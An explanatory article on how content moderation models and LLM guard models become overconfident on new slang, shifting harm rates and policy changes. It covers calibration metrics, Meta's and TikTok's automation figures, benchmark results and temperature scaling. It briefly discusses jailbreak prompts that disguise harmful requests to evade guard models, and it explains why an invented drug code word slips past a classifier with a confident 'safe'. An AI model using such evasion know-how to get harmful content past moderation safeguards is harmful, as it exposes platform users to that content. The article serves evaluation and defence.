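# Overconfidence of moderation models on new slang and new kinds of harm

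## How confidence scores decide which posts people review

Content moderation means checking posts against an online platform's rules, then leaving them up, limiting their reach or removing them. The largest platforms receive far more posts than any staff could read. ITWeb reported that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads. That implies a total of about 35 billion uploads in three months. A machine-learning model therefore examines posts first, and people review a small share of them.

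A confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that the model attaches to its decision, usually determines whether a person reviews a post. The model acts alone when the score is high, and a person decides when it is low. This works as long as high scores go with correct decisions. But content changes when drug sellers coin a new word, users invent a kind of abuse that the training examples do not cover, or a riot fills the platform with posts unlike last week's. If the model misjudges such a post with a high score, no reviewer gets the chance to catch the mistake. A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its actual accuracy. Many studies of changing content measure only accuracy, which does not show whether a model is overconfident.

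### From a post to a decision

A platform might have three rules, against drug sales, threats and scams. The model converts the text of a post into numbers and combines them using weights it learned in training to get one raw total *z* for each rule. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts each total into a harm score between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimated probability that the post breaks that rule. In the simplest design, the highest of the three scores determines what happens to the post.

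Suppose the platform sets two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.9. The system allows posts that score below 0.1 and removes posts that score above 0.9. People review the posts in between, a range called the review band.

| Post | Raw total | Highest harm score | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy birthday Nan, cake at four" | −3.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 | stays up, no review |
| "Somebody should teach that referee a lesson" | 0.2 | 0.55 (threats) | 0.55 | goes to a reviewer |
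| "Send us your PIN to claim the prize" | 3.5 | 0.97 (scams) | 0.97 | comes down, no review |

For a yes-or-no decision, confidence is the larger of the harm score and one minus the harm score. With these thresholds, the system acts without human review whenever its confidence exceeds 0.9, whether it classifies the post as harmful or harmless. The birthday post's harm score of 0.02 is a decision, at confidence 0.98, that the post is harmless, so no staff member looks at it unless a user reports it.

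Real systems have more parts. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), filed under the European Union's Digital Services Act, describes rate limits that stop bots from posting too fast and matching tools that recognise copies of material Meta has already banned. Models then estimate how likely a post is to violate a given policy, and typically take no action, remove the post, or demote it so that fewer people see it. Models also choose posts for human review based on severity, how fast a post is spreading, and how likely it is to violate a policy. User reports go to the same review teams. As a result, two posts with a harm score of 0.5 can be handled quite differently.

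People don't review every post that enters the queue. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that large language models take some posts out of review queues when the company is "highly confident" that the posts break no rule. This adds a second confidence threshold for allowing posts, applied to those already queued for review.

Thresholds are also a policy choice that platforms can change. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. It then raised the removal thresholds of its automated systems, among other steps, and reported half as many mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. The prevalence of most kinds of violating content hardly changed, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to more sharing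 of such material and partly to its effort to remove less by mistake. Raising a removal threshold reduces false alarms (harmless content flagged) but increases misses (harmful content left up), unless reviewers have time for the posts that no longer come down automatically.

### Calibration and error ranking

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy: P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*. If it makes 1,000 decisions at 0.9 confidence, 900 should be right. If only 700 are right, the model is overconfident by 0.2. Even a well-calibrated model can leave many harmful posts up. Among a million posts with a perfectly calibrated harm score of 0.02, 20,000 break a rule, and they all stay up because their scores are too low to trigger removal or review.

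The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 800 decisions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while another 200 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 70% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so it adds the overconfidence in the upper bin to the underconfidence in the lower one.

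Error ranking, a separate property, is how well confidence scores place wrong decisions below right ones, whatever their absolute values. A common measure is the probability that a randomly drawn right decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking scores 1 and random ranking scores 0.5.

Statisticians call it selective prediction when a model decides only the posts it is confident about and passes the rest to people. Coverage is the share of all posts that the model decides alone, and selective risk is the error rate among those posts. If the model decides 800 of 1,000 posts and gets 40 of the 800 wrong, coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 40/800, or 0.05.

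A model can be well calibrated but bad at ranking its decisions, or the reverse. For example, a model that gives each of 100 decisions a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right has an ECE of zero, but its ranking score is 0.5 because the 20 errors have the same confidence as the correct decisions. The platform can therefore only automate all 100 decisions or none. A second model that gives its 80 right decisions 0.99 and its 20 wrong ones 0.95 ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.2. Under the thresholds above, it decides all 100 posts without human review and gets 20 wrong.

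Badly calibrated scores are easier to fix when their ranking is good. Raising the confidence requirement to 0.97 sends all 20 errors to human reviewers. But finding that value requires correctly labeled examples of the content, and none exist yet for a word that dealers coined last week.

Good calibration on average can also hide overconfidence on new slang. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions at confidence 0.95 and gets 9,500 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If 100 of those posts use new slang, the model could be right about only 40 of them and still reach 9,500 by being right about 9,460 of the other 9,900. A calibration check on all the posts would not reveal the problem. Only a check on unfamiliar content can show whether the model is well calibrated there.

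### Three ways the content can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the content used to train or calibrate a model and the content it now receives. Here, *x* is a post and *y* is its correct label, harmful or harmless.

New inputs change P(x) because posts appear that don't resemble the training posts, while the rule for judging them stays the same. If dealers invent the word "zorbies" for a pill, the stream will contain advertisements with a word that isn't in the training data. The model still produces a score for them because the function above returns a number for any input.

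When the share of harmful posts changes, P(y) changes. After a large data breach, for example, scammers might send the same old messages far more often, so that scams go from 1% of posts to 10%. Each message looks the same as before, so the model still ranks posts as well as it did, but its scores are no longer calibrated and are now too low. The odds that a post is a scam have risen by a factor of (0.10/0.90)/(0.01/0.99), which is 11. A post whose harm score of 0.05 was correct last month now has a true probability of about 0.37. The system still computes 0.05 and allows the post, although a probability of 0.37 falls in the review band.

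When a word's meaning or a moderation rule changes, P(y | x) changes, so the same text now deserves a different label. Dealers could adopt the word "pancakes" instead of an invented one, and nothing about the text would look new. Platforms also cause this kind of shift whenever they rewrite a policy. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would move its enforcement against "violence inducing conspiracy networks" under a different policy, and would remove QAnon and Antifa content when the post itself contains signals of a threat. A model trained on decisions made under the old policy may confidently reproduce them.

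These types are idealised, and one event can bring all of them at once. The distinction still matters for catching errors, because a detector for unusual text has some chance of flagging a made-up word like "zorbies" but very little chance of flagging an ordinary word like "pancakes".

### Three kinds of model

The source of the confidence score depends on the model. A fine-tuned classifier is a general text model, such as Google's BERT, that developers have trained further on labeled posts. Its score comes directly from the function described above. These classifiers identified explicit slurs reasonably well but struggled with sarcasm, coded language and culturally specific abuse, according to *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, a Help Net Security article about a survey by Google researchers.

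A guard model, such as those in Meta's Llama Guard family, is a language model trained to label text, often chatbot prompts and replies, as safe or unsafe. The model writes its label as a word, so the natural harm score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" relative to "safe". An administrator can add a new policy to the model's instructions without retraining it.

The remaining option is a general language model that receives the written policy and the post, then outputs an answer on whether the post breaks the policy. The confidence score can be the probability of the answer word, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, or a percentage the model outputs on request, and these scores may differ. Help Net Security reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, achieved an F1 score above 0.75 on standard toxicity tests without any examples in the prompt, matching or exceeding non-expert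 human annotators. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly toxic with the share of toxic items flagged, so it measures the model's accuracy but not its confidence.

Putting policies in the prompt helps when a rule changes, because an operator can edit the text the same day. It helps less with a new code word, because somebody has to notice the word before adding it to the prompt.

Large models are also too expensive to run on every post. The survey found that platforms therefore send easy cases to small, fast models and keep large ones for ambiguous content. If a platform uses the small model's own confidence to identify easy cases, an overconfident small model will settle posts that the large model might have judged correctly. The survey also documents toxicity scores from a single commercial service that varied significantly between evaluation periods. When scores drift like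 this, a fixed threshold of 0.9 does not keep selecting the same posts.

Much of the recent research on confidence tests guard models on chatbot text, so its numbers may not carry over to platforms. Chatbot prompts are typically written for a machine to understand, but posts are written for other people, who often share a slang. A post's meaning can also depend on an image, a thread or the account behind it. Test sets for guard models tend to contain a large share of unsafe items, because researchers need enough of them to count errors, whereas TikTok removes about one video in 200. As the scam example showed, a different share of harmful items is enough to make confidence scores miscalibrated. Findings about error ranking may carry over somewhat better, but that would need testing on posts.

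### How much machines decide alone

Platforms publish figures for automated removals, mostly because European law requires them to. Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025, and Meta says 19.3 million of those removals (81%) were automated. The automated share varies greatly depending on which rule the content broke.

| Rule | Removals | Automated share |
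|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.94 million | 99% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1.61 million | 71% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11% |
| All rules | 23.80 million | 81% |
| All rules except spam | 12.86 million | 66% |

Spam accounts for much of the 81% headline figure. The automated share is much higher for restricted goods, a category that includes drugs and therefore much coded language, than for bullying and threats. Some automated removals will have come from matching tools rather than a model's score, so 81% is an upper limit on the share of removals based on confidence scores.

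TikTok's share is higher. Its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, and TikTok says 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*). Outsiders have trouble checking such numbers. The EU keeps a public database with an entry for each moderation action, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier comparisons in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation while their database entries did not describe the actions as fully automated. The paper's own analysis of the first reports under a common EU template, for the second half of 2025, found that some platforms were still submitting conflicting information.

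The bigger gap is that all these figures count removals, so they leave out posts that the system wrongly allowed. Meta's indicator of accuracy is the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary posts on Facebook alone, the rates by language run from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The closest figure to a count of misses comes from people who reported a post and complained when Meta left it up. They filed 1.9 million complaints about ordinary content, after which Meta removed 190,252 items. That figure covers only posts that someone both reported and complained about, and the readers who understand a coded drug advertisement may well be customers with little reason to report it.

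Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta wrote in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in a quarter. Even for 100 billion items, 0.1% is 100 million. The figure again measures accuracy, and because it is a share of all items, the error rate among removals could be much higher.

### Meta's move to language models

Until recently, people reviewed the posts in the review band. Meta began to change this in 2025, when it started using language models to clear posts from review queues. In a March 2026 announcement, the company said it would rely less on outside contractors and deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the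 new tools are built on large language models. Meta plans to have people keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

In the announcement, Meta claims that its systems can adapt to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". It also lists areas where adversaries constantly change tactics, such as drug sales and scams, as work better suited to machines. So Meta plans to give machines the areas where new words appear fastest. Its examples of success are detecting impersonated celebrities and a fake shop, and catching twice as much adult solicitation. These are encouraging, but none tests whether the systems can recognize a new code word. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, were more cautious. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote in *Meta’s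 Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with coded language and that safeguards must keep pace with fast-breaking crises.

The change has apparently been quick. The Financial Times reported, as relayed in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, that language models had replaced about half of all human moderation requests in 2025 and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some content types by the end of the year. The dates are a little uncertain because heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays the same report, gives no year for the first figure and puts the 90% target at the end of 2026. If "requests" means items that would otherwise have gone to a reviewer, then many posts with a harm score of 0.55 now go to another model instead of a person.

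Meta defends the switch by saying that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. That average could hold even if the systems do worse than people on the small fraction of posts with new slang. The 13% figure would also be the same whether the systems made all their errors at a confidence of 0.6, where a threshold would catch them, or at 0.99. The Financial Times reports that the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, which contain no rulings on harms nobody had yet recognised. It also reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing from both models, so the thresholds need to be reset whenever the model changes.

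Employees object mainly to false alarms and to the pace. In November 2026, several told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). They described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and said that users find it harder to get wrong decisions fixed. Their accounts are anonymous and include no error counts, and Meta disputes them. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to evaluate every model continuously after deployment, with accuracy tracking and alerts for unexpected changes. But heise online reported that critics inside the company consider the metrics for judging the models' performance insufficient, which Meta denies.

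## How reliable the scores are on familiar kinds of content

The company figures so far show how often automated decisions stand, but not how often a decision made at 0.9 confidence is right. Researchers have measured that for models anyone can download, using public test sets of hate speech, threats, drug requests and other long-recognised harms. Their results are the baseline for judging the effect of new slang. If a model's confidence already exceeds its accuracy by 0.2 on familiar content, a gap of 0.2 on new slang doesn't show that the slang made the model more overconfident.

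### Three ways to read a score

A classifier's raw total *z*, from the network's output layer, is the logarithm of the odds that the post breaks the rule. Its sign gives the label, and its distance from zero gives the confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)). A total of 2 or −2 gives a confidence of 0.88, 4 gives 0.98, and 8 gives 0.9997. Near the top of the scale, large differences in the total barely change the confidence.

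A language model computes a raw total for every token, meaning every word or word fragment it could output next. The harm score uses only the totals for the two possible answers:

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

This is the same function the classifier uses, with *z* equal to z_unsafe − z_safe. Ignoring the other tokens can hide the fact that the model mostly isn't choosing either answer. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.92 over words that aren't answers, the harm score is still 0.75.

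The letters that the prompt assigns to the answers matter too. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for moderation models, Hu (2026) asked models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it alone. Swapping the two letters reversed the main type of error in 4 of 12 combinations of model and test set. In one of them, Google's Gemma-2-9B flagged 26% of harmless items and missed 6% of harmful ones before the swap, and flagged 4% and missed 46% after it. These results measure accuracy, but the confidence score comes from the same two tokens, so the swap may affect it too.

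Some commercial services hide token probabilities, so their users have to rely on the confidence that a model states in words or numbers. Hu asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Scores like this are coarse. If thousands of posts share a score of 9, the platform can't use the score to decide which to review first.

### How training pushes scores towards 0 and 1

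Developers train a classifier on labeled posts by adjusting its weights to lower the penalty −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 when *p* is 0.9, 0.010 when *p* is 0.99, and 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. It never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing scores towards 0 or 1 even on posts the model already labels correctly. Once the model gets nearly all its training posts right, multiplying every raw total by a constant greater than 1 is an easy way to lower the penalty further. Totals on unseen posts then move further from zero as well, including those with the wrong sign.

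The same penalty can also restrain confidence, because it is 4.6 when a model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01. A model that still makes mistakes on its training posts therefore receives a large penalty for the confident ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how closely the model has fitted its training data, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that modern deep networks can be overconfident after training.

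For language models, the training method makes a large difference to how reliable the scores are. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, each on 500 examples from OpenAI Moderation, a public set of prompts with safety labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to output the correct label directly, under the penalty above. In reinforcement learning, it writes reasoning before giving a label, and receives a reward if the label is right. The table gives the range of ECE across the three sizes, on held-out prompts from OpenAI Moderation and on XSTest, which the models did not train on.

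| Stage | ECE, OpenAI Moderation | ECE, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16–0.24 | 0.15–0.23 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.04–0.05 | 0.07–0.12 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.11–0.12 | 0.12–0.20 |

Reinforcement learning gave somewhat higher accuracy on OpenAI Moderation (88–89% compared with 84–88%) but left most confidence scores close to 1. The absolute numbers are probably too favorable, because Yaldiz and colleagues chose which version of each model to report based on test-set results.

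They also examined why the scores stay so high. When they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the untrained models, at least 94% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no low-confidence answers to reward. They then replaced the model's reasoning about a prompt with reasoning from another prompt that reached the opposite label. The model switched its answer in 92–100% of the moderation cases, again with a probability near 1. So the answer token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to a label, not how likely the label is to be correct.

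One remedy trains the model to assign equal probability to the possible answers whenever its answer is wrong. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on OpenAI Moderation to 0.07–0.09 and barely changed accuracy.

Yaldiz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which preference training, which rewards the answers people like, made token probabilities less well calibrated. The effect of ordinary training on confidence stated in words is harder to predict. The model generates its confidence rating as text, and nothing makes "9 out of 10" correspond to being right nine times in ten unless developers reward that match, which several research groups have tried.

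### General language models on Safety-Flag

Hu's benchmark combines 198 to 200 items from each of seven public test sets, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. BeaverTails has pairs of chatbot prompts and replies, XSTest mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones, and Ethics has everyday moral judgments. WildGuard and Aegis add more prompts, including attempts to trick a chatbot. Only ToxiChat and ToxiGen look much like posts on a platform. ToxiChat contains dialogue derived from Reddit, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about social groups, many of them hostile without using a slur.

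Six open general language models labeled every item under the same instructions. They have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Hu ranks all of them except Qwen2.5-32B, which ran only once and at mixed numerical precision.

| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Error rate, no review | Error rate on the rest after reviewing the least confident half |
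|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.205 | 0.084 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.255 | 0.120 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.322 | 0.247 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.464 | 0.332 |

All six ranked models are overconfident, with ECE from token probabilities ranging from 0.127 to 0.368. They also have a higher average training penalty than a model that gave every item a harm score of 0.5. That model would average 0.69, while the six range from 0.73 for OLMo-2-7B to 2.44 for Qwen2.5-7B. They label items more accurately than chance, but their confident errors raise the penalty more than their confident correct answers lower it. Bigger commercial models may do better, though OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini still had an ECE of 0.146. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before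 answering, had an ECE of 0.109, so reasoning doesn't always produce the extreme scores that Yaldiz and colleagues found.

A single ECE can conceal very different behaviour on harmful and harmless content. Suppose a model flags nearly everything, always at a confidence of 0.90. Of 100 harmful items it gets 92 right, and of 100 harmless items it gets 15 right. All 200 decisions fall in one bin, so the calculation is short:

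- all items: |107/200 − 0.90| = 0.365
- harmful items: |92/100 − 0.90| = 0.02
- harmless items: |15/100 − 0.90| = 0.75

Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B erred in the other direction, missing 54% of harmful items, and its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones.

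If OLMo behaved the same way within each class on a platform where one post in 200 breaks a rule, its overall ECE would fall to roughly 0.06. It would look well calibrated but still miss more than half of the harmful posts.

Calibration also varies between kinds of familiar content. OLMo's ECE was 0.039 on Aegis but 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of harmful items. On ToxiChat, the Reddit-derived set, four of the six models had an ECE of about 0.1 or less. A platform that measured an ECE of 0.4 on a new kind of abuse would need to know how much ECE varies among established harms before attributing the result to novelty.

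### What review of the least confident half achieves

Hu tested error ranking by sorting items by confidence, removing the least confident half as if people had reviewed them, and measuring the error rate in the half the model would decide alone. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 0.173 to 0.084, which means about 76% of its errors were in the reviewed half, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. OLMo-2-7B's error rate fell from 0.322 to 0.247, with about 62% of its errors in the reviewed half.

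Choosing the ranked model with the lowest ECE would have meant choosing OLMo, whose confidence is a poor guide to what needs review. Part of this weakness comes from comparing confidence across test sets. When Hu reviewed the least confident half of each set separately, OLMo's average error rate fell to 0.193. The same confidence score apparently indicates a different chance of error on different kinds of content, and a platform that applies one threshold to everything has the same problem.

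For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but worse at separating errors from correct answers. Agreement among five repeated answers was even worse at separating them for five of the models, and about the same as stated confidence for OLMo. A platform might prefer stated confidence for showing to staff, but token probability is the better choice for routing posts when it is available.

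These error rates apply to English test sets in which half of the items are harmful, with a fixed half of all items going to human reviewers. Platforms usually fix a score threshold instead, so the share of posts sent to reviewers varies. If most scores are close to 1, a threshold of 0.9 sends far fewer than half of the posts to reviewers, so they catch fewer errors.

### Guard models

Hu ran four guard models on the same items but left out Ethics, because guard models are not designed to judge everyday morality. The first row gives the average for the six general models.

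| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models (average) | 0.329 | 0.182 | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.076 |

All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models' average and were better calibrated, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so much of what it missed was outside its instructions. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlaps with the test sets of the same names. Without the overlapping sets, the guard models' average calibration error (ECE) was 0.13, still lower than the general models' 0.205.

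An earlier and broader study, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks of prompts and chatbot replies. Even the best guard for prompts, WildGuard, had an average ECE of 0.144, and the best for replies, MD-Judge, had 0.114. Several guards, among them Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their decisions at a confidence between 0.9 and 1, while MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards gave less extreme scores. Three versions of Llama Guard mostly erred by calling harmful content safe. On real chatbot queries from ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 missed 50% of the toxic ones and flagged 5% of the others.

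Liu and colleagues also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a chatbot's safeguards, often with odd strings of characters or elaborate role play. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 0.462 on these prompts and 0.208 on the chatbots' replies to them. The disguise changes the prompt much more than the reply, which may explain the difference. ECE also varied with the chatbot that wrote the reply. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.105 on replies from Llama 2 and 0.494 on replies from another chatbot, Solar. There were only 69 replies from Llama 2 and 45 from Solar, so chance could account for some of this gap.

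A high ECE on changed input shows that a model's scores have become unreliable, but it doesn't by itself show that they have become too high. WildGuard's jailbreak results are an example. The model had an F1 score of 92.8% on the disguised prompts and an ECE of 0.349. An F1 that high means that at most 13.4% of its decisions were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong decisions. More than half of the 0.349 must therefore come from correct decisions with too little confidence, unless the two figures are based on different readings of the model's answer.

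Newer guards' scores are not clearly more reliable. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured an average ECE across seven benchmarks of 0.127 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard, compared with 0.095 for the older Llama Guard 3. Their own generative guard, which scores how well each label explains the text, averaged 0.088. The gap between the two Llama Guards is much wider on the training penalty, which is 1.69 for version 4 and 0.47 for version 3. The newer model must be making some errors with extremely high confidence, and ECE barely reflects how extreme that confidence is.

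ECE values from different studies are hard to compare. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues report 0.145 and Lek and colleagues report 0.077. Testing whether a new kind of content has made calibration worse therefore requires measuring ECE on both familiar and new content in the same study, with the same prompt and the same method of reading the score.

### Temperature scaling and other corrections

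The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the raw total by a constant *T*:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. To find *T*, one picks the value with the lowest average penalty on labeled examples that the model did not train on. Hu fitted a temperature for each general model on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. At a temperature of 9, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.62. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, for instance from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral-7B.

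Those gains depend on having labeled examples of the same content. When Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest and applied them to other benchmarks, the effects were much smaller. The original Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuard prompts fell only from 0.286 to 0.260, whereas a temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's own training data lowered it to 0.199. For MD-Judge, the XSTest temperature raised the average ECE from 0.114 to 0.145. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) instead trains guards for semantic robustness, so that the score depends on a text's meaning rather than its wording. It reports calibration comparable to or better than that of temperature scaling, without any training aimed at calibration.

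Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. It measures the model's bias on a blank input and subtracts that bias from the raw score of each real item. Liu and colleagues found that this method worked best for most guard models on prompts, while temperature scaling worked better on replies.

The correction's advantage on prompts depends a lot on the choice of test sets. Llama Guard 2 gave a blank input a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the correction adds about 4.5 to the log-odds of harm for every item, which turns a harm score of 0.05 into 0.83. On HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, the guard's expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.303 to 0.148. On OpenAI Moderation, where about two-thirds of prompts are harmless, it rose from 0.137 to 0.394. The harmless share is far higher among social media posts, so the correction would probably make calibration worse on a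 platform. Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates the model's bias toward one label from a batch of real, unlabeled items. It raised Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts from 0.161 to 0.213, probably because the batches contained very unequal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

Even a perfectly fitted temperature *T* cannot change the order in which confidence ranks items for routing. The scaled confidence in a yes-or-no decision with logit *z* is 1/(1 + e^(−|z|/T)), which grows with |z| for any positive *T*. If a model wrongly allows a threat at *z* = −5 and correctly flags a scam at *z* = 1, the wrong decision therefore has the higher confidence at every *T*.

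| Temperature | Confidence, missed threat | Confidence, correctly flagged scam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.562 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.525 |

Changing the temperature cannot put the missed threat's score below the scam's. The platform can lower both scores until both posts fall in the review band, but moving its thresholds would do the same. For OLMo, with a temperature of 2.7, a threshold of 0.9 on the corrected score is equivalent to a threshold of 0.997 on the original one.

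Platt scaling, a slightly more flexible method, multiplies the raw total by one constant and adds another. The added constant can change labels and rank a confident miss below a hesitant correct flag in confidence. But it shifts every post's score by the same amount, so a missed threat and a birthday greeting that both started at −5 still end up with the same score. Separating them requires information missing from the original score, which is one reason researchers are building generative guards and separate models that learn when to escalate a post. For OLMo, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.125 to 0.048 but left the error rate after reviewing half of the items unchanged at 0.247.

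## Why a model can be sure about a word it does not know

A classifier's confidence depends on how far the raw total lies from zero, and an unknown word doesn't necessarily bring the total closer to zero. The classifier can therefore be sure about the post "zorbies for sale, message me" and not pass it to a reviewer, even though dealers have only just invented the word "zorbies".

### How an unknown word gets a confident "safe"

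Language models split text into words and word fragments from a fixed list, so they accept any string of letters. A model might split "zorbies" into "z", "orb" and "ies", which all occur in many other words. Each fragment has a list of numbers that the model learned in training, and the network adjusts those numbers using the surrounding words. In "zorbies for sale", the ending suggests a plural noun and "for sale" suggests a product. The result may therefore resemble what the model computes for toys or shoes, and no step checks whether the whole word is new.

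The classifier then turns all this into a raw total. This made-up example uses a simple sum to show the principle, although real networks combine words in more complicated ways. Every post starts at −4.0 because most training posts were harmless. "Oxy" is established slang for the opioid oxycodone, and "pancakes" is an ordinary word that dealers have recently adopted.

| | "oxy" | "zorbies" | "pancakes" |
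|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| "for sale, message me" | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| The product word | +6.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Raw total | 3.3 | −2.8 | −3.6 |
| Harm score | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Confidence | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Outcome | comes down | stays up | stays up |

"Zorbies" adds almost nothing to the total, so the score stays near its starting value, which is a confident "safe". "Pancakes" makes the classifier even more confident, because it learned the word from recipes and breakfast photos.

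A low score is a sensible default for a post with no sign of harm, and it may be well calibrated for such posts on average. But if 90 out of 100 posts about zorbies are drug advertisements, the classifier is right about only 10% of them, even though its confidence is 0.94.

The default also depends on the training data. If half the training posts had been harmful, the starting value would be near zero, and a post with no other evidence would get a confidence of about 0.5. Most posts on a real platform are harmless, so a classifier well calibrated on them will have a starting value below zero.

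A general language model that reasons before answering has a better chance, because it can use clues such as a dosage or a mention of another drug. But if its reasoning leads to the answer that zorbies are probably toys, that answer may still have a confidence near 1, as in the tests by Yaldiz and colleagues.

### How a familiar word causes a false alarm

The same sum can also make the model confidently flag a harmless comment. Suppose "black", "white", "attack" and "brutal" add 2.2, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.2 to the total because they often appeared together in racist threats. A chess fan's comment that White's attack on Black is brutal then gets −4.0 + 6.5 = 2.5, which is a harm score of 0.92. If the removal threshold is 0.9, the system removes the comment without review.

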